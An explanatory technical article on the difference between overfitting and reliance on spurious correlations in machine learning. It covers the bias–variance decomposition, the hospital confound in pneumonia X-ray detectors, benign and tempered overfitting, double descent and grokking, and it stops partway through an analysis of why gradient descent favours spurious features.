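# Overfitting and spurious correlations in machine learning, and whether learning relations reduces them

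## What is overfitting, and how does it differ from relying on a spurious correlation?

In machine learning, a training procedure takes example inputs paired with correct answers and searches for a rule, called a model, that reproduces those answers. The model is useful only if it also works on new inputs, and it can fail there in two ways that look similar from the outside. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of the particular examples it was trained on. It relies on a spurious correlation when it uses a pattern that is real in its training data, and would appear again in more data of the same kind, but does not hold in other kinds of data.

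A popular idea is that models generalise better to unfamiliar data if they capture broader structure, such as relations between things, causes or physical laws. Any test of this idea has to distinguish overfitting from reliance on spurious correlations, because reducing overfitting can leave a model just as reliant on a spurious correlation, and sometimes makes it more reliant.

### Training error and test error

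For an input x with correct answer y (the label), a model f makes a prediction f(x). A loss function scores each prediction. For numerical answers, the usual loss is the squared error, (y − f(x))²; for categories, it may be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error is the average loss over the training data. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest training error.

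Users care about the expected error, which is the average loss over all the examples that the data source could produce. Nobody has all of those examples, so developers estimate the expected error by measuring the average loss on a test set kept out of training. This estimate is unbiased provided nobody has already used the same test set to choose between models. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the expected error.

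The estimate applies only to data from one source. Statisticians describe a source by a probability distribution over input-label pairs. Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one, for example because they were collected at another hospital or in a later year. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets always produces an ID test.

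### A line and a polynomial through ten points

Suppose someone takes ten measurements, at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. The true relation is a straight line, and each measurement adds independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ². They use least squares to fit a straight line, which has two adjustable coefficients, and a polynomial of degree nine, which has ten.

With ten coefficients, the polynomial can pass exactly through all ten points, so its training error is zero. The line misses most of the points. In general, least squares with k coefficients and n points leaves an average training error of (1 − k/n)σ², which is 0.8σ² for the line. Judged by training error alone, the polynomial is the better model.

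Now suppose we repeat the ten measurements at the same positions. The new noise is independent of the old, and the expected squared error is now (1 + k/n)σ², which is 1.2σ² for the line and 2σ² for the polynomial. The polynomial copied the old noise in full, so its expected error includes σ² from the old noise and σ² from the new.

Between the measured positions things get much worse. At x = 0.5 the polynomial's prediction is a weighted sum of the ten measurements, with weights that reach 3.3 in size and mostly alternate in sign. The squares of the weights add up to about 37.7, so the polynomial typically misses the true line there by about six standard deviations of the noise. The fitted line misses by about half of one. (In the middle of the range, at x = 4.5, the polynomial is hardly worse than the data themselves. The damage is near the ends.)

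So the penalty depends heavily on where the new inputs fall. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) notes that many textbook intuitions come from tests that reuse the training inputs with new noise, while machine learning tests models on new inputs as well. She argues that this difference alone explains part of why modern results seem to contradict the textbooks.

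If the residuals, the distances between the curve and the data, are much smaller than the known uncertainty of the measurements, the model is fitting random fluctuations. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives this warning sign alongside a similar example, a degree-19 polynomial fitted to data with a quadratic shape.

Writers disagree about what counts as overfitting. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) uses the term for the generalisation gap itself. *Forget Me Not* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which training accuracy rises while generalisation gets worse. Under the gap definition, even the straight line fitted to the ten points overfits, although it has exactly the right form, because its error is 0.8σ² on the training points and 1.2σ² on fresh data. A stricter definition avoids this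 problem by requiring that a model fit accidents of its training sample and therefore have a higher error on fresh ID data than necessary. The polynomial overfits in this sense because a line fitted to the same ten points has lower error on fresh ID data.

### Bias, variance and noise

The standard way to take the expected error apart is the bias–variance decomposition. Let y = f(x) + ε, where f is now the true relation and ε is noise with variance σ². Imagine drawing many training sets, fitting a model f̂ to each, and writing f̄(x) for the average of their predictions at x. For a new measurement at x,

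E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ².

This follows from writing y − f̂ as ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because the new noise is independent of the training set and the average of f̂ is f̄.

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over infinitely many training sets. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes when the training sample changes. The last is noise in the new measurement, which no model can remove. At x = 0.5 in the example, neither fit is biased, because the true relation is a straight line, and a straight line is also a polynomial of degree nine with most coefficients at zero. The two fits differ only in variance, which is 0.29σ² for the line and 37.7σ² for the polynomial. If the true relation were strongly curved,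 the line would have a bias that no number of measurements could remove, which is called underfitting.

More flexible models usually have less bias and more variance, so the classical curve of test error against flexibility is U-shaped. *Machine Learning* (2025) associates underfitting with high bias and overfitting with high variance, but adds that very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Every term in the bias-variance decomposition refers to a single distribution, so a low total does not guarantee low error on any other distribution.

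### Chance patterns from searching many features

Models with flexible curves can overfit, but so can a simple model that chooses from many features (measurable properties of the input). Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, simulated 500 datasets of 50 examples each, with between 10 and 5,000 features. The features and the label were all random noise. They then found the feature that correlated most strongly with the label. With 1,000 features, the largest correlation is typically a little under 0.5 in absolute value, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

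The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. For a single noise feature, the correlation r in a sample of n = 50 has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.14. Its distribution is roughly normal, so the probability that |r| exceeds some value t is roughly exp(−nt²/2). Among p features, the expected number beyond t is then about p·exp(−nt²/2), and this drops to one at

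t = √(2 ln p / n).

Fan and colleagues prove that the largest correlation grows at this rate when the sample is large relative to ln p. For 1,000 features and 50 examples, the formula gives 0.53, which is somewhat too high because 50 examples are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

The exact calculation uses the fact that r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the equivalent result that r² follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. For the largest of 1,000 correlations to stay below some level half the time, each one may exceed it with a probability of only about 0.0007. With 48 degrees of freedom, that probability corresponds to a t value of about 3.6, which converts to r = 3.6/√(48 + 3.6²) ≈ 0.46. The same steps give about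 0.26 for 10 features, 0.38 for 100 and 0.51 for 5,000.

If we collect 50 fresh examples and recompute the winning feature's correlation, we get another random draw around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The feature won only because of the particular examples in the first sample. A chance pattern is a regularity that, like this one, appears in one sample but not in the next from the same distribution.

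A model can also pick a chance pattern over a real one. Fan and colleagues describe a label that equals 2X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus noise. If some irrelevant feature X₉ happens to correlate 0.5 with that noise, a selection procedure may well pick X₉ ahead of X₂, even though X₉ has no effect on the label. A model that picks several such features can combine them, which raises the apparent fit further. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) gives an example with real data, in which a model that selected 25 of 47,292 gene-expression measurements produced fitted values that correlated 0.92 with the outcome. The sensible comparison for that figure is the best fit that 25 features could have achieved on pure noise in a sample of the same size, which is well above zero.

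*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), like much of the statistics literature, calls these chance patterns "spurious correlations", but machine-learning researchers mostly use that phrase for patterns that would also appear in a fresh sample.

### The pneumonia detector

The standard example of relying on a spurious correlation comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

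A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. On new scans from Mount Sinai alone it scored 0.805, and on those from NIH alone 0.733. A model can do better on the mixture than on either part because the origin of a scan is strong evidence about the diagnosis when 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans had pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the mixed scans by hospital alone gets an AUC of 0.861.

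They then tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the rate in each system. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the two training systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The amount of data and overall pneumonia rate were the same in both cases, but the hospital system was a much better predictor of pneumonia in the second.

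The heatmaps that highlighted a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image, came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. Accounts of the case often get this wrong. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), for instance, describes the pneumonia model as detecting the token. The hospital network identified the source of over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans correctly. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

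The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia. The interval around the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the intervals for the engineered training sets also overlap. The pooled network did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on one system, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. With the natural data, the clearest harm was to the developers' estimate of how good their model was. The sign that the predictions themselves got worse comes from the engineered sets.

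None of this was overfitting in the strict sense. Zech and colleagues ended training when performance on a separate tuning set stopped improving, reported only scores on held-out scans, and distinguished the failure from overfitting.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that fits the X-rays well. Split the input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious. They satisfy the definition if

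- in the training distribution, y depends on z_spurious even when z_core is known;
- in the distribution where people use the model, y is independent of z_spurious once z_core is known.

The signs of disease in the lungs are the core feature, and the marks that show which hospital a scan came from are the spurious one. In the pooled data, a scan from Mount Sinai is more likely to be labeled "pneumonia" than a scan from elsewhere with equally suspicious lungs. Within the Indiana data, all the scans come from the same place, so their origin doesn't help predict the label.

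*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead defines core features as those whose distribution given the label, P(x_core | y), is the same in training and testing, and spurious features as those for which it differs. This definition can disagree with that of Tanaka and colleagues. If a correlation reverses in use, the feature still carries information about the label, so it may not meet their second condition, but a model that relies on the old correlation will perform badly. The broader reading is more useful here, in which a spurious feature predicts the answer in the training distribution but not, or not in the same way, where the model is used. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and treats ease of learning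 as part of the concept.

Under any of these definitions, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is used. In statistics, by contrast, a spurious correlation is any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon drives both, and neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and predicts the tide quite well, so in machine learning brightness would count as a good feature. But a stable feature is not always useful. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A detector that relies on the tube might score well in every hospital and still miss the untreated patients it is needed for.

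A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated one in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners, so shape and position fitted the training data equally well. The network used position. It passed a test with the same layout but dropped to guessing once the positions changed. The network learned position rather than shape because of its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a model to learn one solution over others that fit the training data equally well, including the architecture and the training procedure.

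Their taxonomy of decision rules leads to the following division of patterns, according to the test that exposes them.

| Pattern | Fresh ID data | OOD data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fails | Fails | A noise feature that correlates 0.46 with 50 labels |
| Spurious | Holds | Fails | Marks of the hospital in an X-ray |
| Stable | Holds | Holds | Signs of pneumonia in the lungs |

Saying that a pattern holds on out-of-distribution (OOD) data always means that it holds on some particular other distribution. For example, a pattern that still holds at a different hospital may fail with a different scanner.

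Strictly speaking, relying on a spurious feature is not overfitting, because it can make a model more accurate on fresh ID data. Many writers use "overfitting" for both of the first two rows, which does little harm in conversation. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of those values changes many descriptive features of the problem but never changes the winner. A model with all the features had an R² (the share of variation that its predictions account for) of 0.85 on ordinary (ID) test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 on both. The first model was therefore the better choice for ID data, despite its lower score on stretched problems.

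### Why remedies for overfitting can leave a shortcut in place

The most dependable remedy for overfitting is more data of the same kind. With 5,000 examples instead of 50, the strongest of 1,000 noise features typically correlates only about 0.05 with the label, so relying on it barely improves the fit to the training data. More data does not shrink the correlation between hospital and pneumonia, because that correlation is a property of the pooled distribution. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of it. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain plenty of opportunities for shortcuts.

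Adding data from other sources is a more promising remedy, but it can also cause the reliance on spurious correlations that it is meant to reduce. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained disease detectors on four public X-ray collections. They trained first on one hospital's data, then on that hospital's data plus a second hospital's, and tested on both hospitals each time. They measured worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy on whichever combination of hospital and diagnosis the model handled worst. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis was the one you would guess from their hospital and fell for the others, as would be expected if the models relied on the hospital. Adding the second hospital nearly always improved detectors for an enlarged heart,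 which is easier to see, but seldom improved pneumonia detectors.

Regularisation is the other usual remedy. It means any restraint on training that favours simpler models, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping early, and it would tame the degree-nine polynomial. Its effect on shortcuts can be the opposite of what one wants. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Under ERM the results on test images were:

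| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Restraining the model barely changes average accuracy but sharply lowers accuracy on the worst group. A restrained model cannot fit every example, and when it is trained to minimize average loss, missing the rare examples whose labels contradict the background raises that loss least. The drop does not occur on every dataset; on one of sentence pairs, early stopping left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.0% compared with 65.7% without it.

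The standard network in the first row of the table classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but only 60% of the worst group's test images. This is an ordinary generalisation gap within one group, and it suggests that the network relied on the background for most images and memorised the exceptions. A single model can therefore both overfit and rely on a spurious correlation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, the strong weight penalty became helpful and worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. This method required information about which background each bird was on during training.

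## How can a network memorise its training data and still predict well?

Sagawa and colleagues' standard bird classifier and the degree-nine polynomial both interpolated their training data, which means that they fitted every example exactly, including any errors in the data. But only the classifier also had a low average error on new inputs. Many different rules fit the same data exactly, so the harm from interpolation depends on which rule the training procedure produces.

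### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabelled every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. These labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can lower its training error only by memorising them. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 85.75% on the test images.

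Random labels barely slowed training and required no changes to its settings. The networks could even memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The experiment troubled researchers because the usual explanation of good prediction relied on capacity, the ability of a class of models to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of it, Rademacher complexity, gives each of the n training inputs a random label s of +1 or −1 and asks how closely the best model h in the class can match them:

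E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ sᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A value near 0 means the class can hardly fit noise, and a value of 1 means it can fit any labels. Theorems bound the expected error by the training error plus a term that grows with this capacity. For a class that fits random labels perfectly, that term is so large that the bound allows error of any size.

The capacity term depends on the class of networks and the images, not on whether the labels are correct. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so a valid capacity term must be at least that large. The same term applies to the correct labels, where it greatly overestimates the gap of 14 points.

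Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that it doesn't help to assume training reaches only a small and simple part of the class, because the same training procedure also reached the networks that memorise random labels. Regularisation doesn't account for the result either. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the network's test accuracy was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them.

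### Double descent

Test error often falls again when a model that can already memorise its training data is made larger, a pattern called double descent. The classical U-shaped curve suggests that the error should only rise. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) demonstrates double descent by fitting a smooth curve to n noisy samples with the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree.

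While p is well below n, the test error follows the U, because adding polynomials first reduces the bias and then increases the variance. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, exactly one combination of the polynomials passes through all the points, and the test error peaks. The degree-nine polynomial with its ten points is an example. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many combinations fit. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the coefficients in whichever direction lowers the training error fastest. If it starts from zero, it arrives at the combination with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. The test error of this solution falls as p grows.

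A single training example can show why the error peaks. Suppose y = wx + ε, where x comes from a standard normal distribution and ε is noise with variance σ². The only coefficient that fits the example is y/x, which equals w + ε/x. If x is close to zero, dividing the noise by x moves the coefficient far from w. If the example has p features instead of one, the minimum-norm fit divides the noise by the length of the vector x, and a vector with many random entries is almost never short. For p above 2, the noise adds σ²/(p − 2) to the expected squared error on a new input, an amount that shrinks as p grows.

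With n examples and p independent standard normal features, the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it. For 100 examples this gives:

| Features | Error added by noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, there is nearly always some combination of features along which the training inputs hardly vary. Fitting the noise along that combination takes a very large coefficient, which produces large errors on new inputs because they vary along it by the normal amount.

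The formula also implies that more data can make predictions worse, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 1,000 features, going from 100 examples to 990 raises the noise term from 0.11σ² to 110σ², because the number of examples is then close to the threshold of 1,000.

A small noise term is not enough for a good model, though. When all features are equally strong, the minimum-norm solution with 1,000 features and 100 examples recovers only about a tenth of the true coefficients, on average. The second descent yields a useful model when the norm favours the features that matter. Legendre polynomials meet this condition for smooth curves, because the degree-ten polynomial needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as a constant does to contribute equally. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low-degree polynomials where possible and high-degree ones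 to fit the rest.

Neural networks show the same pattern, at least when some labels are wrong. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as networks get larger and as training gets longer, and gives an example with 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels incorrect. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that label noise raises the peak and shifts it to larger models, but that some networks have no peak.

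Few developers will run into this peak in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that ordinary regularisation is expected to remove it, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find one. In the single example, regularising with a penalty λ on the squared coefficient changes the fitted coefficient from y/x to xy/(x² + λ), which no longer grows without limit as x approaches zero.

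### Hiding the noise in weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm fit can absorb all the noise in its training labels and still predict almost as well as possible. They describe the inputs by the directions in which they vary. Suppose that the inputs vary a lot in k strong directions and only slightly in a large number of weak ones. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

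σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the expected squared error. Here R is the effective number of weak directions. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in weak direction i, then R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is simply the number of weak directions when they all have the same variance and is smaller when a few of them dominate.

The k/n term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n examples, like the 2/10 for the straight line's two coefficients. For the n/R term, suppose there are R weak directions of equal variance λ. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about Rλ, and the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular when R is large. The model can therefore fit the noise εᵢ in example i by adding εᵢ/(Rλ) times the weak part of that input to its coefficients, which hardly changes its predictions for the other examples.

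A new input is almost perpendicular to all these additions too. Its overlap with the weak part of any one training input is typically about λ√R, so εᵢ changes the new prediction by roughly εᵢ/√R. The n contributions are independent, so their variances add up to σ²n/R.

With 10 strong directions, 1,000 examples and 100,000 equal weak directions, k/n and n/R are both 0.01. The model has memorised the noise in 1,000 labels, and this adds about 0.02σ² to its test error, up to constant factors.

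With only 1,100 weak directions, the training inputs overlap heavily, so absorbing the noise in one label disturbs the predictions for the others. By the exact formula for equal directions, the weak directions alone add about 10σ² of error, which is the double-descent peak again. Bartlett and colleagues prove in general that when R is too close to n, the extra error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

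The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough, or they absorb the signal along with the noise. Suppose each strong direction in the example has a variance of 1. If each weak direction has a variance of 0.0001, their variances sum to 10, and the fit shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1%. If each has a variance of 0.01, the sum is 1,000 and the strong coefficients shrink by half.

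This theorem is about linear regression, and Bartlett and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to deep networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that even for linear models, when the fit minimises a norm other than the usual sum of squares, how well it predicts can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

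Bartlett and colleagues' result popularised the phrase "benign overfitting", though under the strict definition a model that predicts as well as possible has not overfitted. Sterkenburg and colleagues follow Curth in calling it "benign interpolation". Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, doubted that benign overfitting describes real networks. They sorted learning procedures by what happens to their expected error on a fixed problem with noisy labels as the training set grows without limit.

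| Type | Expected error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest achievable | Networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Above the lowest, but better than guessing | Networks trained until they interpolate; nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Infinite, or no better than guessing | Polynomials with as many coefficients as points |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is the simplest example of tempered overfitting. Suppose two classes are cleanly separated but a random 10% of all labels are wrong. The best possible rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. Nearest neighbour disagrees when either the copied label or the new label is wrong, but not both. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, however much training data there is.

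Mallinar and colleagues trained a large network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 while flipping different proportions of the training labels. Flipping more labels caused more test errors, and the extra errors remained as the training set grew. Overfitting was therefore tempered in networks that fit every training label. The benign networks in the table are those whose training stopped before they had memorised the noise.

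This is consistent with the theorem, because Bartlett and colleagues mostly considered problems in which the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples. Here the problem stays fixed as examples are added. In the worked example, going from 1,000 examples to 50,000 with the same 100,000 weak directions raises the error those directions add from 0.01σ² to about σ².

Deep networks may still fit noise in a way that does little harm to their predictions. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. For the first 100 passes through the data, their largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000. After that the loss fell again, even though the network had by then fitted most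 of the wrong labels.

Kubo and colleagues also compared the network's internal responses to correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class. The responses to the two groups grew more different during training, mainly in the later layers, and correctly classified test images produced responses close to those for the correctly labelled images. This would allow a network to handle the mislabelled images separately. But the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent, so separation cannot be the whole explanation.

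### Did anything need rethinking?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a network's ability to memorise its training data and still predict well is less mysterious than has been claimed. The older advice was to prevent overfitting by restricting what a model can represent. Wilson instead recommends a very flexible model with a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. His main example is a high-degree polynomial whose training loss includes a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on higher-degree terms, so the fit uses them only if they are needed to match the data. In his experiments on three problems, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as an unpenalised one and a quadratic at every training-set size. A penalised degree-150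 polynomial fitted both simple curves and pure noise, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did with images.

He also argues that an old theorem already covers these cases. Before seeing any data, assign each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

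A natural choice is to halve a model's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an expected error of at most 24%. Memorising 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, at 3.3 bits per label, and the bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Unlike a capacity bound, this one differs between real and random labels. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

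Wilson doubts that the optimiser is the main reason training finds compressible networks, because even choosing weights at random until the training loss is low can yield networks that predict competitively. He suggests that in large networks, simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than overfitted ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that nothing here contradicts the classical theory, whose guarantees cover only simple classes of models or methods that trade fit for simplicity. But they object to explaining good prediction by the simplicity of individual models. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class, and they hold whatever the world is like. The simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects it to good prediction. The compression bound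 is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language. They say this is an assumption about the data, and that calling it Occam's razor does not justify it.

This seems right, but most of Wilson's argument still holds. The bound is valid for any weights chosen in advance, so a small value is a guarantee for that network. It cannot, however, explain why photographs allow a short description when random labels do not. Wilson answers with the empirical observation that real data and large networks both tend towards short descriptions. That may satisfy researchers who want to know whether a model will predict well, but it leaves open why learning works at all.

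### Grokking

In grokking, a network can start to predict well long after it has fitted its training data, whereas in the cases so far the two mostly happened at about the same time. A typical task is arithmetic modulo a prime, where the network is trained on some entries of an addition table and has to predict the rest. Its accuracy on the training entries soon reaches 100%, but its accuracy on the rest stays low until much later in training, when it rises sharply.

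One explanation, which Kubo and colleagues attribute to Liu and colleagues, is that networks with large initial weights take longer to reach a solution that generalises. This can happen in a linear model with more features than training examples, where gradient descent alone cannot change any part of the initial coefficients that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. That part does not affect the training predictions but adds error to predictions for new inputs. Weight decay, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly at every step, removes it slowly. If each step multiplies the coefficients by 0.9999, shrinking the unwanted part a hundredfold takes about 46,000 steps, and the model may have fitted its training data long before that.

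Other explanations focus on what the network learns. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which the network first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features and only later learns better ones. Kubo and colleagues describe a proposal that networks learn different patterns at different speeds, and that grokking occurs when the pattern that generalises takes longer to learn. These accounts can all be true, since large initial weights are one reason features may change slowly.

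The jump is partly an effect of measurement. An answer counts as wrong until it is the model's top choice, so steady progress can look like a sudden rise in accuracy. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that plots of the loss show a less dramatic change, and that internal measures can improve steadily before the jump.

It is also unclear how common grokking is. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, it appears mostly with small algorithmic datasets, weakens as the dataset grows, and on other data requires unusually large initial weights. But Kubo and colleagues cite reports of grokking in image classifiers and in the training of large language models.

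### The same distribution

All these results concern error on new data from the training distribution. Even the unseen entries in the addition table come from the same table as the training entries.

Bartlett and colleagues measure how much more error a fit has than the best linear rule for the training distribution. If a mark that a hospital leaves on its scans predicts the diagnosis there, the best rule uses the mark. If the mark also varies strongly between scans, the minimum-norm fit will learn to use it too. The fit can then meet the technical definition of benign overfitting and still fail at another hospital, where the mark doesn't predict the diagnosis.

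Noise that was harmless before can also become harmful when the distribution changes. If the new inputs have 100 times the variance of the training inputs in the weak directions, the contribution of those directions in the worked example rises from 0.01σ² to σ². The bird classifier's mistakes on new waterbirds over land also suggest that memorising exceptions does not correct the rule they contradict.

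## Why does training favour a spurious feature when a reliable one is available?

Signs of disease are often ambiguous, so a pneumonia detector can predict the training labels better by also using the marks of a hospital. The bird classifier's use of the background is harder to explain, because a bird's shape identifies it on any background.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this harder case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, making the task as easy as they could. The core feature fully determines the label, a linear rule can use it, and its distribution is the same in training and in use. The spurious feature takes only two values and is independent of the core feature among examples with the same label. Training still gives weight to the spurious feature, and a small version of the task shows how.

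### One gradient step

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals 2y in 95% of the training examples (the majority) and −2y in the other 5% (the minority). For the birds, the core feature would be shape and the spurious one background. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. The margin of an example is y times this sum, and it is positive when the prediction is right:

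- majority: w_c + 2w_s
- minority: w_c − 2w_s

Logistic regression minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−margin)). At each step of gradient descent, each example changes each weight in proportion to y times the feature times 1/(1 + e^margin). This last factor, the example's pull, is 0.5 when the margin is zero and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin have little influence.

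If both weights start at zero, every example has a pull of 0.5. The average push is then

- core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- spurious: 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2) = 0.9

The spurious weight moves 1.8 times as far as the core weight. After one step with a learning rate of η, the majority examples have a margin of 2.3η and the minority examples have a margin of 0.5η − 1.8η = −1.3η, so the classifier classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly.

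Suppose a spurious feature of size B agrees with the label in a proportion p of cases. After the first training step, the model misclassifies the minority of cases where they disagree if B²(2p − 1) is greater than 1. B is squared because the feature's size affects both how far its weight moves and how much that weight then contributes to the prediction. At size 2, this happens when p is above 62.5%. At size 1, it never happens, however strong the correlation. So training can favour a spurious feature partly because it is prominent in the input, like a background that fills most of a photograph.

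### Statistical skew

With unlimited training, this classifier would ignore the spurious feature. The core feature separates the two classes perfectly, so making the weights larger always lowers the loss, and the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The smallest margin here is w_c − 2|w_s|, and any spurious weight reduces it, so the maximum-margin solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, regardless of the proportions of majority and minority examples.

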